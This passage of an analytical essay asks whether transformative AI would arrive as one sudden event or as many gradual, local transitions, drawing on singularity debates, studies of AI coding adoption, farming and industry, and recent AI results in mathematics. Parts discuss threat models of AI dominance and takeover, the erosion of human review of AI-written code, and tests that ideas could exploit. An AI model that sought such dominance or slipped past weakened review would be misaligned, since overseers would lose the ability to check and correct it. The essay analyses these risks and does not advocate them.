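Benford's "every" is too strong, because the result depends on how quickly the resistance grows. A drag of 0.01·I starts at the same strength as a drag of 0.01·I², but it soon becomes negligible beside the growth term and delays the explosion only from year 20 to about year 21. So it matters whether obstacles use up a growing or a shrinking share of the gains as machines improve. A shortage of electricity might use up a growing share, while software bugs might use up a shrinking one if better machines are also better at fixing them.

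The physicist Michael Nielsen raised a similar objection in *Singularity* (1998), asking what would happen if a superintelligence could get around the resistance, and what would stop the rest of humanity from following once an interruption had ended. But he thought Benford had shown that the time a transition takes for an individual and the time it takes for a large group need separate arguments. Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing would become infinite, but disagreed that superhumans would have to rely on everyone else, because they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

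Max More was more specific about what would slow change down. He pointed out that humans have not managed to make themselves much cleverer, and he saw no reason why human-level AI should do so immediately. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains began to appear. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", the rapid but continuous change he later described to Kurzweil.

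More's argument assumes that a superintelligence would have to work through the existing economy. He allowed one exception, which was that physical changes might not take long if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he wrote that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. In later replies to readers of his newsletter, More wrote that AI had so far shown no sign of speeding up economic growth. He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, and past growth figures can't rule that out.

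The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko had stopped believing in a single point at which development would speed up without limit. He thought forecasters tend to fix on whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to slow down. They had focused in turn on world population, energy use, space travel and computing power. He remembered working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

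Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. People could cross it at many points, and it would keep moving as they advanced. He thought most people had already lost sight of where technology was going. In this sense, there are as many singularities as groups of observers. But the term describes what people understand. A single event could still affect everyone at once, even if each group had stopped understanding technology at a different time.

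### The race between invention and diffusion

Sandberg asked in his contribution to the symposium whether technological change would pull groups of people further apart. A group that adopts a useful technology early gains an advantage, which helps it get the next one early too. If inventions build on one another faster than knowledge of them spreads, the gaps will keep growing, and one small group might end up far ahead of everyone else.

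He also described forces that work the other way. People can read published research or buy the technology. An advanced group gains from trading with a less advanced one, and teaching its partners makes them better customers. Technologies also seemed to be spreading faster than before. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost everyone who had one was rich, but by the time Sandberg wrote, owning one was no longer a sign of status.

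In a simple model of the race, a leader's technology grows at a rate g, and a follower invents nothing but closes the gap at a rate d by copying. The follower settles at a fixed fraction, d/(d + g), of the leader's level. With d at 50% a year and g at 10%, that fraction is 83%. The absolute gap still grows exponentially, as Sandberg warned, but the follower's fraction stays constant. In the example with drag, where growth never exceeds 25% a year, a follower with the same d that starts level with the leader always stays above two-thirds of the leader's level. In an explosion, g rises without limit and the follower's fraction falls towards zero.

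Sandberg also argued that as knowledge grows, a project needs experts from more fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in everything without hiring so many that it becomes a large one. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. AI considerably weakens this argument. A company whose model has expert knowledge of chemistry, law and chip design can run thousands of copies of it and may need far fewer outside specialists than Sandberg assumed.

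The use of AI has spread quickly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and described the American lead as modest and shrinking. But programmers who use a model can't necessarily build one, so AI use can spread across the world while only a few companies are able to make the best models.

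In the email debate after the symposium (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested a more worrying possibility, that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others hung back, causing a strain he called "social shear". Hanson replied that growth had long been like this, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. Vinge imagined that the gap between rich and poor countries might give way to gaps between one city block and the next.

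### Four conditions for dominance

Sandberg also asked when a technology could give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
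- The owner is clearly willing to use the technology to dominate, even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally.

His test case was nuclear weapons, which did not make the United States dominant because it could not control their development worldwide. The history fits his conditions well. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The United States learned of the test only afterwards, when aircraft picked up the fallout. Soviet spies had been inside the American project during the war. The United States was also unwilling to use its monopoly for conquest. The condition that came closest to being met was that nothing could stop the weapon, but in 1946 the United States had only about ten bombs, too few to subdue a country the size of the Soviet Union.

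Advanced AI might meet some of these conditions more easily. A system that could examine most of the world's communications and satellite images would probably be better at finding rival projects than American intelligence was in 1949. Training a leading model also takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, but the finished model is much easier to hide because it is a set of files, which a spy can copy. Willingness would depend on who or what was in control, and Bostrom suggested that an AI might lack a government's restraints.

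Today's AI clearly fails the condition about preventing rivals. Several companies have strong models, and Transformer estimated that China was only seven months behind the United States. An AI also needs chips and electricity, which other people can cut off unless it has its own infrastructure. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to become a dominant technology because there would already be earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. The AI industry has all three in 2026.

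But even a seven-month lead could be enough during an intelligence explosion. The chance of meeting all four conditions is also higher than the product of their separate probabilities, because a system so capable that nothing could stop it would probably be good at detecting and stopping rivals too.

A disaster can also happen without anyone dominating. Vinge imagined two countries with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take very big risks. Neither country would have met Sandberg's conditions, but Vinge thought the race might end in human extinction.

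### Newer versions of the argument

Eric Drexler developed a version of this argument for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers build many systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these tasks are steps in AI development, so AI could speed up AI research without any one machine redesigning itself. The whole collection might reach superintelligent ability without being a single agent with its own goals.

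Drexler accepted that people could build such an agent, but thought they could get the benefits without one. The industry has since moved partly in the other direction, with the leading companies training general-purpose models and selling them as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. His expectation that automation would take over AI research task by task has held up better.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on how people take up AI than on how developers build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its large effects will take decades. They distinguish four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion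 is the spread of its use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Each process has its own speed limits, so a burst of invention does not automatically speed up the rest.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Such problems are hard to find without trying a system in the real world, and safety limits how fast anyone can do that. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar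 cycle of practice and improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that figures on access exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. These figures predate the agents of 2026, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their forecast. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that he still expected large effects to take decades because so many things had to go right before better AI could produce them.

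They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that a team of ten professional forecasters statistically tied with a team of the ten best AI systems. The humans' lead had shrunk from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a small further improvement by the AI systems would be enough to refute it.

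The larger disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design. In a footnote to the follow-up, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and works differently. That is a serious gap in an argument against a single event, since an army can use a new system without waiting for a market to adopt it.

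Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept that an intelligence explosion is happening but deny that it will produce one giant mind. They argue that earlier explosions came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger primate groups, language, and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system could do more than he could. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, in shifting groups with their own rules and institutions. In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan went further, saying the singularity had already happened, because companies could build things, such as a Boeing 747, that no individual fully understood.

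Evans and his colleagues also cite their earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that reason in writing before they answer. They found that the models' reasoning resembled a conversation between people who question and correct one another, even though the models had been rewarded only for right answers and not trained to reason this way. When the researchers encouraged this kind of reasoning, accuracy on hard problems improved.

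This evidence about reasoning doesn't count against the single-event picture, because if one model can debate itself productively, one company can own all the participants. A social intelligence explosion could also be fast. When Vinge ranked the possibilities in 1998, he put a very hard takeoff in a finely distributed network first. Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. That is a reason to spend less on such policies, but the technology might still be built, and their paper gives no estimate of how likely that is.

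### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Software is the best place to look for friction, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

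AI had large effects on the early stages of the work and much smaller ones on the later stages. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The study also found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in four app marketplaces, though hardly at all in one, while total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any.

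Demirer and his colleagues explain this by weak links. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and more code doesn't help much if they can't keep up. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of human effort. Below 1, there is a ceiling. If the two inputs count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

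Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, X is code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

Data support this resistive term, but the researchers could not measure software quality directly and had no figures for programs that companies write for their own use. The ceiling also exists only as long as human effort stays fixed and necessary.

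*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that had started to remove that limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone normally reviews before it is added. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

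The company got close to its target, but only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and took roughly nine months of use to double. The setting was about as favourable as a company could offer, with unlimited access to commercial tools. Even so, the transition was local in a literal sense, since most of the gain was in the company's newer projects and older ones barely benefited.

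Code review became the bottleneck, as each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse, although developers can only reverse mistakes they have noticed.

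The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, comments on pull requests made with AI had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate, and comments on the rest to 46%. The share of ordinary pull requests that got formal human review stayed at about 80%, so reviewers were still approving code but discussing it less.

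These studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that friction slows AI's effects. They also show that some of this friction is people checking the AI's work, and that a company under pressure to go faster may remove it. A shortage of customers for new apps slows AI's benefits without making anyone safer. Careful review, the friction that weakened in these studies, also slows things down, but it catches dangerous mistakes.

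### Whether one transition could overtake the rest

Even if most transitions are slow and local, one of them could move fast enough to make the others irrelevant. AI research is the obvious candidate, because it faces fewer outside obstacles than medicine or transport. A company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. The results also improve the tools that every other field uses. Better AI for reading scans helps a hospital with one task, but automating AI research might make a laboratory better at everything, including persuasion, weapons design and keeping its lead.

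This is a strong objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, because much of their evidence comes from fields such as medicine and driving. Slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence about what happens inside an AI company. They could reply that the company would still need things outside itself to gain power over the world, and that rivals can copy what it learns.

In the model of a leader and a follower, with copying at 50% a year, doubling the leader's growth from 10% to 20% lowers the follower from 83% to 71% of the leader's level. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but a change of that size would not be enough to leave rivals behind. Five doublings from 10%, to 320% a year, would lower the follower to 14%. Faster AI might also speed up copying, which would help the follower.

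The length of the leader's head start would be a useful warning sign. If progress accelerates and the head start stays at seven months, the gap in ability grows, but if the head start shrinks, other laboratories are copying the leader fast enough to keep up.

### Copies that fail together

Many separate transitions are safer than one mainly because when one fails, other places can still help. That depends on failures being independent, which they may not be if everyone uses the same few models.

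Suppose a hundred hospitals each use an AI that has a 1% chance of failing seriously in any year. On average, one AI will fail each year, whether or not the hospitals use the same model. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all the hospitals use one model and the fault is in the model itself, there is a 1% chance each year that all hundred fail together, and then no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

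Ordinary software has already failed like this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend resilience and decentralisation. Their picture is therefore partly a policy proposal. If a few companies end up supplying the AI for most of the economy, each field could still change gradually, but one fault could affect all of them.

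The problem is worse for a society of agents. Evans and colleagues compare their AI institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. But a courtroom would not work if the same person filled all three. Copies of one model that check each other's work, such as an AI reviewer approving code written by another copy, may share the same blind spots. Giving the copies different instructions and permissions changes their behavior somewhat, but it doesn't remove a flaw they all learned in training.

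One advantage of shared models is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct every copy it controls at once, whereas a hundred hospitals with different systems would each have to find and fix their own flaws. This helps when a flaw shows up early in a few places, but much less when a rare situation, such as a financial panic or a coordinated cyberattack, triggers it everywhere on the same day.

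## Farming, industry and mathematics as tests of the two pictures

Growth equations and imaginary hospitals show only what could happen. People have already been through two changes large enough to compare with a singularity, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and mathematicians are now going through a smaller one. For each, we can ask how many times it began, how it spread, and whether anyone went back.

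### Farming began in many places and sometimes failed

In a 2014 review, Greger Larson and colleagues counted at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East were growing wheat and barley by about 11,500 years ago, and people in China took up rice and millet within the next few thousand years. Farmers in Mexico had squash about 10,000 years ago and maize about 9,000 years ago. Highlanders in New Guinea were planting crops such as bananas around 7,000 years ago, and people in eastern North America began with squash and sunflowers about 5,000 years ago. People in the Americas and New Guinea lived across the sea from the Middle East and grew different plants, so they are very unlikely to have got the idea from there.

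These beginnings, on several continents, all came after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, although modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years without farming. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the ice-age climate had been too dry and too changeable for farming to work anywhere. If they are right, one change in the climate made all the beginnings possible, though no group depended on another to start farming.

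Farming began slowly in each place where it arose. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen, while domesticated wheat keeps them until someone harvests it. In the Fertile Crescent, domesticated wheat took something like two or three thousand years to replace wild wheat in the fields. Farming then spread across Europe at an average of about one kilometre a year. At that speed it would have taken about 7,000 years to travel the 7,000 kilometres from the Fertile Crescent to the Yangtze, but people there started growing rice long before it could have arrived.

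Some farming populations returned, at least partly, to foraging. In 2012, Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller published a study of radiocarbon dates for cereal grains and wild foods such as hazelnuts from across the British Isles. Cereals arrived around 4000 BC, but between about 3300 and 1500 BC people mostly gave them up and lived by herding animals and gathering wild plants. The population also fell. People built Stonehenge during this period, so organised society survived the move away from crops. Stevens and Fuller suspected that a worse climate was the cause. Rosie Bishop replied in 2015 that people in parts of Scotland had kept growing barley throughout, which makes the retreat from crops more local than the original paper suggested.

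In 2013 Stephen Shennan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the continent. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population, assuming that more people leave more remains. In most of the regions they studied in central and north-western Europe, the population grew quickly after farming arrived and then crashed, in some places by perhaps 30% to 60%. They found no link with the climate and tentatively suggested that the farming societies had caused the crashes themselves. Archaeologists dig more at some kinds of site than at others, which can skew this measure, but the team tested the booms and busts against simulated data and found most of them too large to be chance.

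A crash is different from a return to the old way of life, and archaeologists can confuse the two. On the Baltic coast of Sweden, people lived mainly on seals and fish for about a thousand years after farmers had settled in the region. Ancient DNA later showed that these people descended mostly from hunter-gatherers, so they were probably the farmers' rivals rather than farmers who had given up farming. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are a clearer case of farmers giving up farming. Their Polynesian ancestors were farmers, but tropical crops would not grow on the islands, so the settlers lived by fishing, sealing and gathering.

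All this is close to the many-transitions picture. But the world no longer has the Moriori's option of living by hunting and gathering. That way of life fed only a few million people before farming began, and there are now more than eight billion.

### Industry began once and spread too fast to begin again

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771. Parliament tried to keep such technology in Britain by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America anyway in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The technology had travelled more than 5,000 kilometres in 19 years, over 250 times as fast as farming had crossed Europe.

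Industry therefore had one main origin, but that doesn't prove only Britain could have started it. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. Nobody can know whether the Chinese would have built steam-powered factories on their own two or three hundred years later, because the British versions reached them first. The number of independent beginnings depends on how quickly the first one spreads compared with how long other people would have needed to develop the same thing themselves. News of a new AI method can cross the world in a day, so we should expect few independent beginnings in AI even if many groups are capable of making one.

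Few societies have gone back to an earlier way of life. The Khmer Rouge made Cambodia do so in 1975, when they emptied the cities and forced everyone to farm. They held power for less than four years, and the reversal was hardly bearable, since about a quarter of the population died.

Industry also affected people who never adopted it. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and less than 2% in 1900. Its share fell partly because output grew enormously elsewhere, but also because Indian spinners and weavers lost their customers to British mills. So even a change confined to one country can prevent another from carrying on as before.

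In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi claimed that the singularity had already happened, in the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918. He went through the features that science fiction gives the singularity and found each of them in the industrial age. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, railways and telegraphs overcame distance, and people became closely tied to machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding.

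Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", and it is short and may be partly a joke, but it shows that little of the usual description of a singularity requires AI. In the terms Bostrom used to analyze Vinge's paper, the nineteenth century had a good deal of Verticality and Unpredictability but lacked Superintelligence, unless a market counts as superintelligent. Shalizi wrote that these systems are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence.

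The economist Brad DeLong agrees that the singularity is in the past but not that it is over. *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) divides the change into two stages. From 1750 to 1870 the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities, and from 1870 to 2010 the world settled into the patterns it is likely to keep. Even in 2010, only about 10% of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year. A transition with one origin can spread quickly by historical standards and still be unfinished after 250 years.

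In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) goes further and argues that history contains no true singularities. In his view, writing, printing, the Black Death, industry and nuclear weapons all brought rapid change that people eventually learned to govern. He includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But European diseases and conquest killed most of the people in the Americas, by one well-known estimate about 90% of them within little more than a century. The Aztec and Inca states did not absorb this, and what happened to their people closely matched the single-event picture, though it was confined to one half of the world.

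### What a world average hides

Robin Hanson tried to fit the whole of this history with one model in his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He used estimates of world output over two million years, many of them DeLong's, and found that three periods of steady exponential growth described them well:

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
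|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another growth mode began and growth again sped up by a factor of 144 to 246, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that such a mode might appear within a century.

The fitted curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the real economy has never doubled that fast for long. Hanson later used 15 years instead. The speed-up from farming to industry then falls to about 60 times, and the next doubling time becomes three weeks to three months. That is still very fast, but it is two to six times slower than the first estimate, so the result depends heavily on the choice of one number. The estimate also generalises from only two speed-ups, and most of the early figures are guesses based on population estimates,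 because nobody measured world output before modern times.

Hanson's model also can't help us choose between the single-event and piecemeal pictures, because it adds up the whole world's output. It shows farming as a single smooth curve, although people began farming in at least eleven places over thousands of years, and many of them suffered crashes along the way. A future economist who plotted world output through the twenty-first century might also see one sharp bend, whether it came from one machine in one laboratory or from ten thousand separate changes in different industries. The model can still support the idea that growth might suddenly become much faster.

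Farming and industry are weak evidence about superhuman minds. In both cases, people made all the decisions. They were roughly as intelligent after the change as before it, they grew old and died, and they could refuse or change course when something went wrong. Crops and steam engines did not design better versions of themselves, and steam engines did not resist being turned off. The two cases are evidence about how human societies take up a technology, and so about the claims of Max More, Narayanan and Kapoor, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether an AI could improve itself quickly or keep control once it had gained it.

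The list is also subject to survivorship bias. If an earlier transition had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to add it, so the fact that people survived every past transition is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What changed in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test in one way, because machines now do much of the intellectual work. In 2023 the leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the summer of 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. In May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases.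 It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI then released 722 papers on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of results, three of which it later withdrew, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. On 26 October it proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, and people had settled it only up to three dimensions. In the same release, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers relied on this assumption about how slow some computations must be.

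Results came from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes how a Claude model at Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, which holds that there is no quick way to calculate the permanent of a table of numbers. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, which can be calculated quickly, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

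The optimization results of 24 November illustrate what this means for a field. Linear programming means finding the best plan when every cost and limit is a simple sum, for example finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the standard simplex method finds the best one by moving along the edges from corner to corner. Early in the subject's history, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that n − d steps can fall short, but only by 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would always be enough.

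OpenAI's answer was no, because there are solids on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. Sophie Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, explains the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. She had not read the proof but believed it because Lean, a program that checks each logical step, had certified it. She doubted that it would matter much in practice, because the smallest solid in the construction seems to have about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and real software doesn't follow the edges exactly anyway.

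OpenAI also settled the field's other big question with a new method for linear programming. Unlike the efficient method known since 1979, it doesn't take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Huiberts wrote that the two results felt inevitable and marked the end of an era.

The news was more personal for Gil Kalai, who had led two Polymath projects, in which anyone could join an online attempt to solve a hard problem. Kalai's projects were on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in 2010, and the sunflower conjecture, about patterns of overlap that large collections of sets must contain, in 2015 and 2016. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), Kalai reported that OpenAI had resolved both conjectures on the same day, and was especially happy about the Hirsch result.

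### Proofs arrived faster than understanding

AI has mainly made proofs easier to produce, and has not finished mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what they meant. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the people who first proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis joined the group studying its disproof. Another result, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, ran to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI let five physicists decide when to release it.

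A certificate doesn't guarantee that people understand the proof, or even that they are reading the right one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem holds either way, but mathematicians had spent weeks trying to follow the paper's proof.

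The volume of papers is another difficulty. Mathematicians and many other scientists post their work on arXiv, a public server where volunteers check that submissions are suitable. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The monthly total took almost eight years to double the first time and about two years the second. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while its staff improved their procedures.

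The cap is a resistive term of the kind Benford had in mind, but it may be a weak one because it affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. If AI allows many more people to write one or two each, the total can keep growing.

About 70% of the 268 graduate students and postdocs surveyed in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The respondents came from almost 60 institutions, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers. Worried people may have been more willing to fill in a survey about AI, and those who said they were less likely to stay may not leave. In July, many of the 20 or so mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI were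 optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future.

If enough of them do leave, progress in mathematics could stall even if AI is far better at it than people. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, imagined such a future in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), though he made clear that it was a story and not a prediction. People who struggled with an old conjecture often found new ones along the way, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out. If AI solves the old problems without anyone having to struggle, and doesn't think of good new ones itself, mathematicians could run short of questions and progress could begin to stall.

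The change in mathematics was far faster than those in farming and industry. It took months, began at two companies that used similar methods, and reached every mathematician with an internet connection. It was also local, and most people's lives went on as before. Theoretical computer science changed at about the same time because it also relies on proofs, but Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) without producing a realistic theory of quantum gravity.

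Some of the changes to mathematics could be reversed. Universities could train and hire as many mathematicians as they used to, and journals could refuse papers that no human can explain. But nobody can make the Riemann hypothesis an open problem again, and a student who had spent four years on one of the 372 families of results can't regain the chance to discover it first.

### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

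In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Patel treats mathematics as a preview of wider progress in AI. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He now thinks AI will be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics.

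Patel accepts that AI is much better at proving things than at inventing theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who found very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a correct proof that nobody can follow disappoints them. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and it can use the method without knowing why it works.

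Patel also argues that AI progress has often come from persistence and from combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Others had already developed its main component, a method called attention, and one researcher told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that had read everything and never got tired might find many such combinations.

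This is a good argument, because in both mathematics and AI research a machine can try many ideas and get a clear answer about each without waiting for a human opinion. But a proof that passes Lean is correct, and the check needs only a computer, whereas in AI research someone has to train a model and measure it, which costs far more and gives a less certain result.

Cost alone might not be a serious obstacle to testing a million ideas. Each attempt in the TasteVal study could use up to 40 hours on one chip. At 40 hours each, a million attempts would take about 4,600 chips for a year, which the largest companies could easily afford. But a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and nobody can run a million full-sized training runs to find out.

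Useless ideas can also look good by chance. If one in a hundred does, a million useless ideas will produce about 10,000 false discoveries. Two more rounds of independent tests would reduce these to about one. But repeating a flawed test won't weed out ideas that exploit the flaw, because they will pass every time.

Cindy Wu, a reader, objected in roughly this way, arguing that someone must first define the measure and that much of the work of building AI is finding one that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. Others might be how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods invented for one task, such as the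 transformer for translation, have often helped with others.

That answers part of the objection. How well a model predicts text is a reliable measure, and it has guided a lot of progress. But companies also want models that give honest advice or can run a project for a month, and no measure of these is nearly as good. The gap matters most for safety, because no program can confirm that a model has the goals its developers intended, whereas Lean can confirm that a proof is valid. If research speeds up only where answers are easy to check, models will gain capabilities faster than anyone learns how to make them safe.

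Another reason for caution is that a correct scientific idea can take decades or longer to be confirmed, as Patel wrote in the introduction to his interview *Terence Tao*. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, his circular orbits gave worse predictions than Ptolemy's system, so anyone judging by predictive accuracy would have rejected his model. AI research may contain similar ideas, and a company that kept only what improved its scores would miss them, though it might still make plenty of progress with others.

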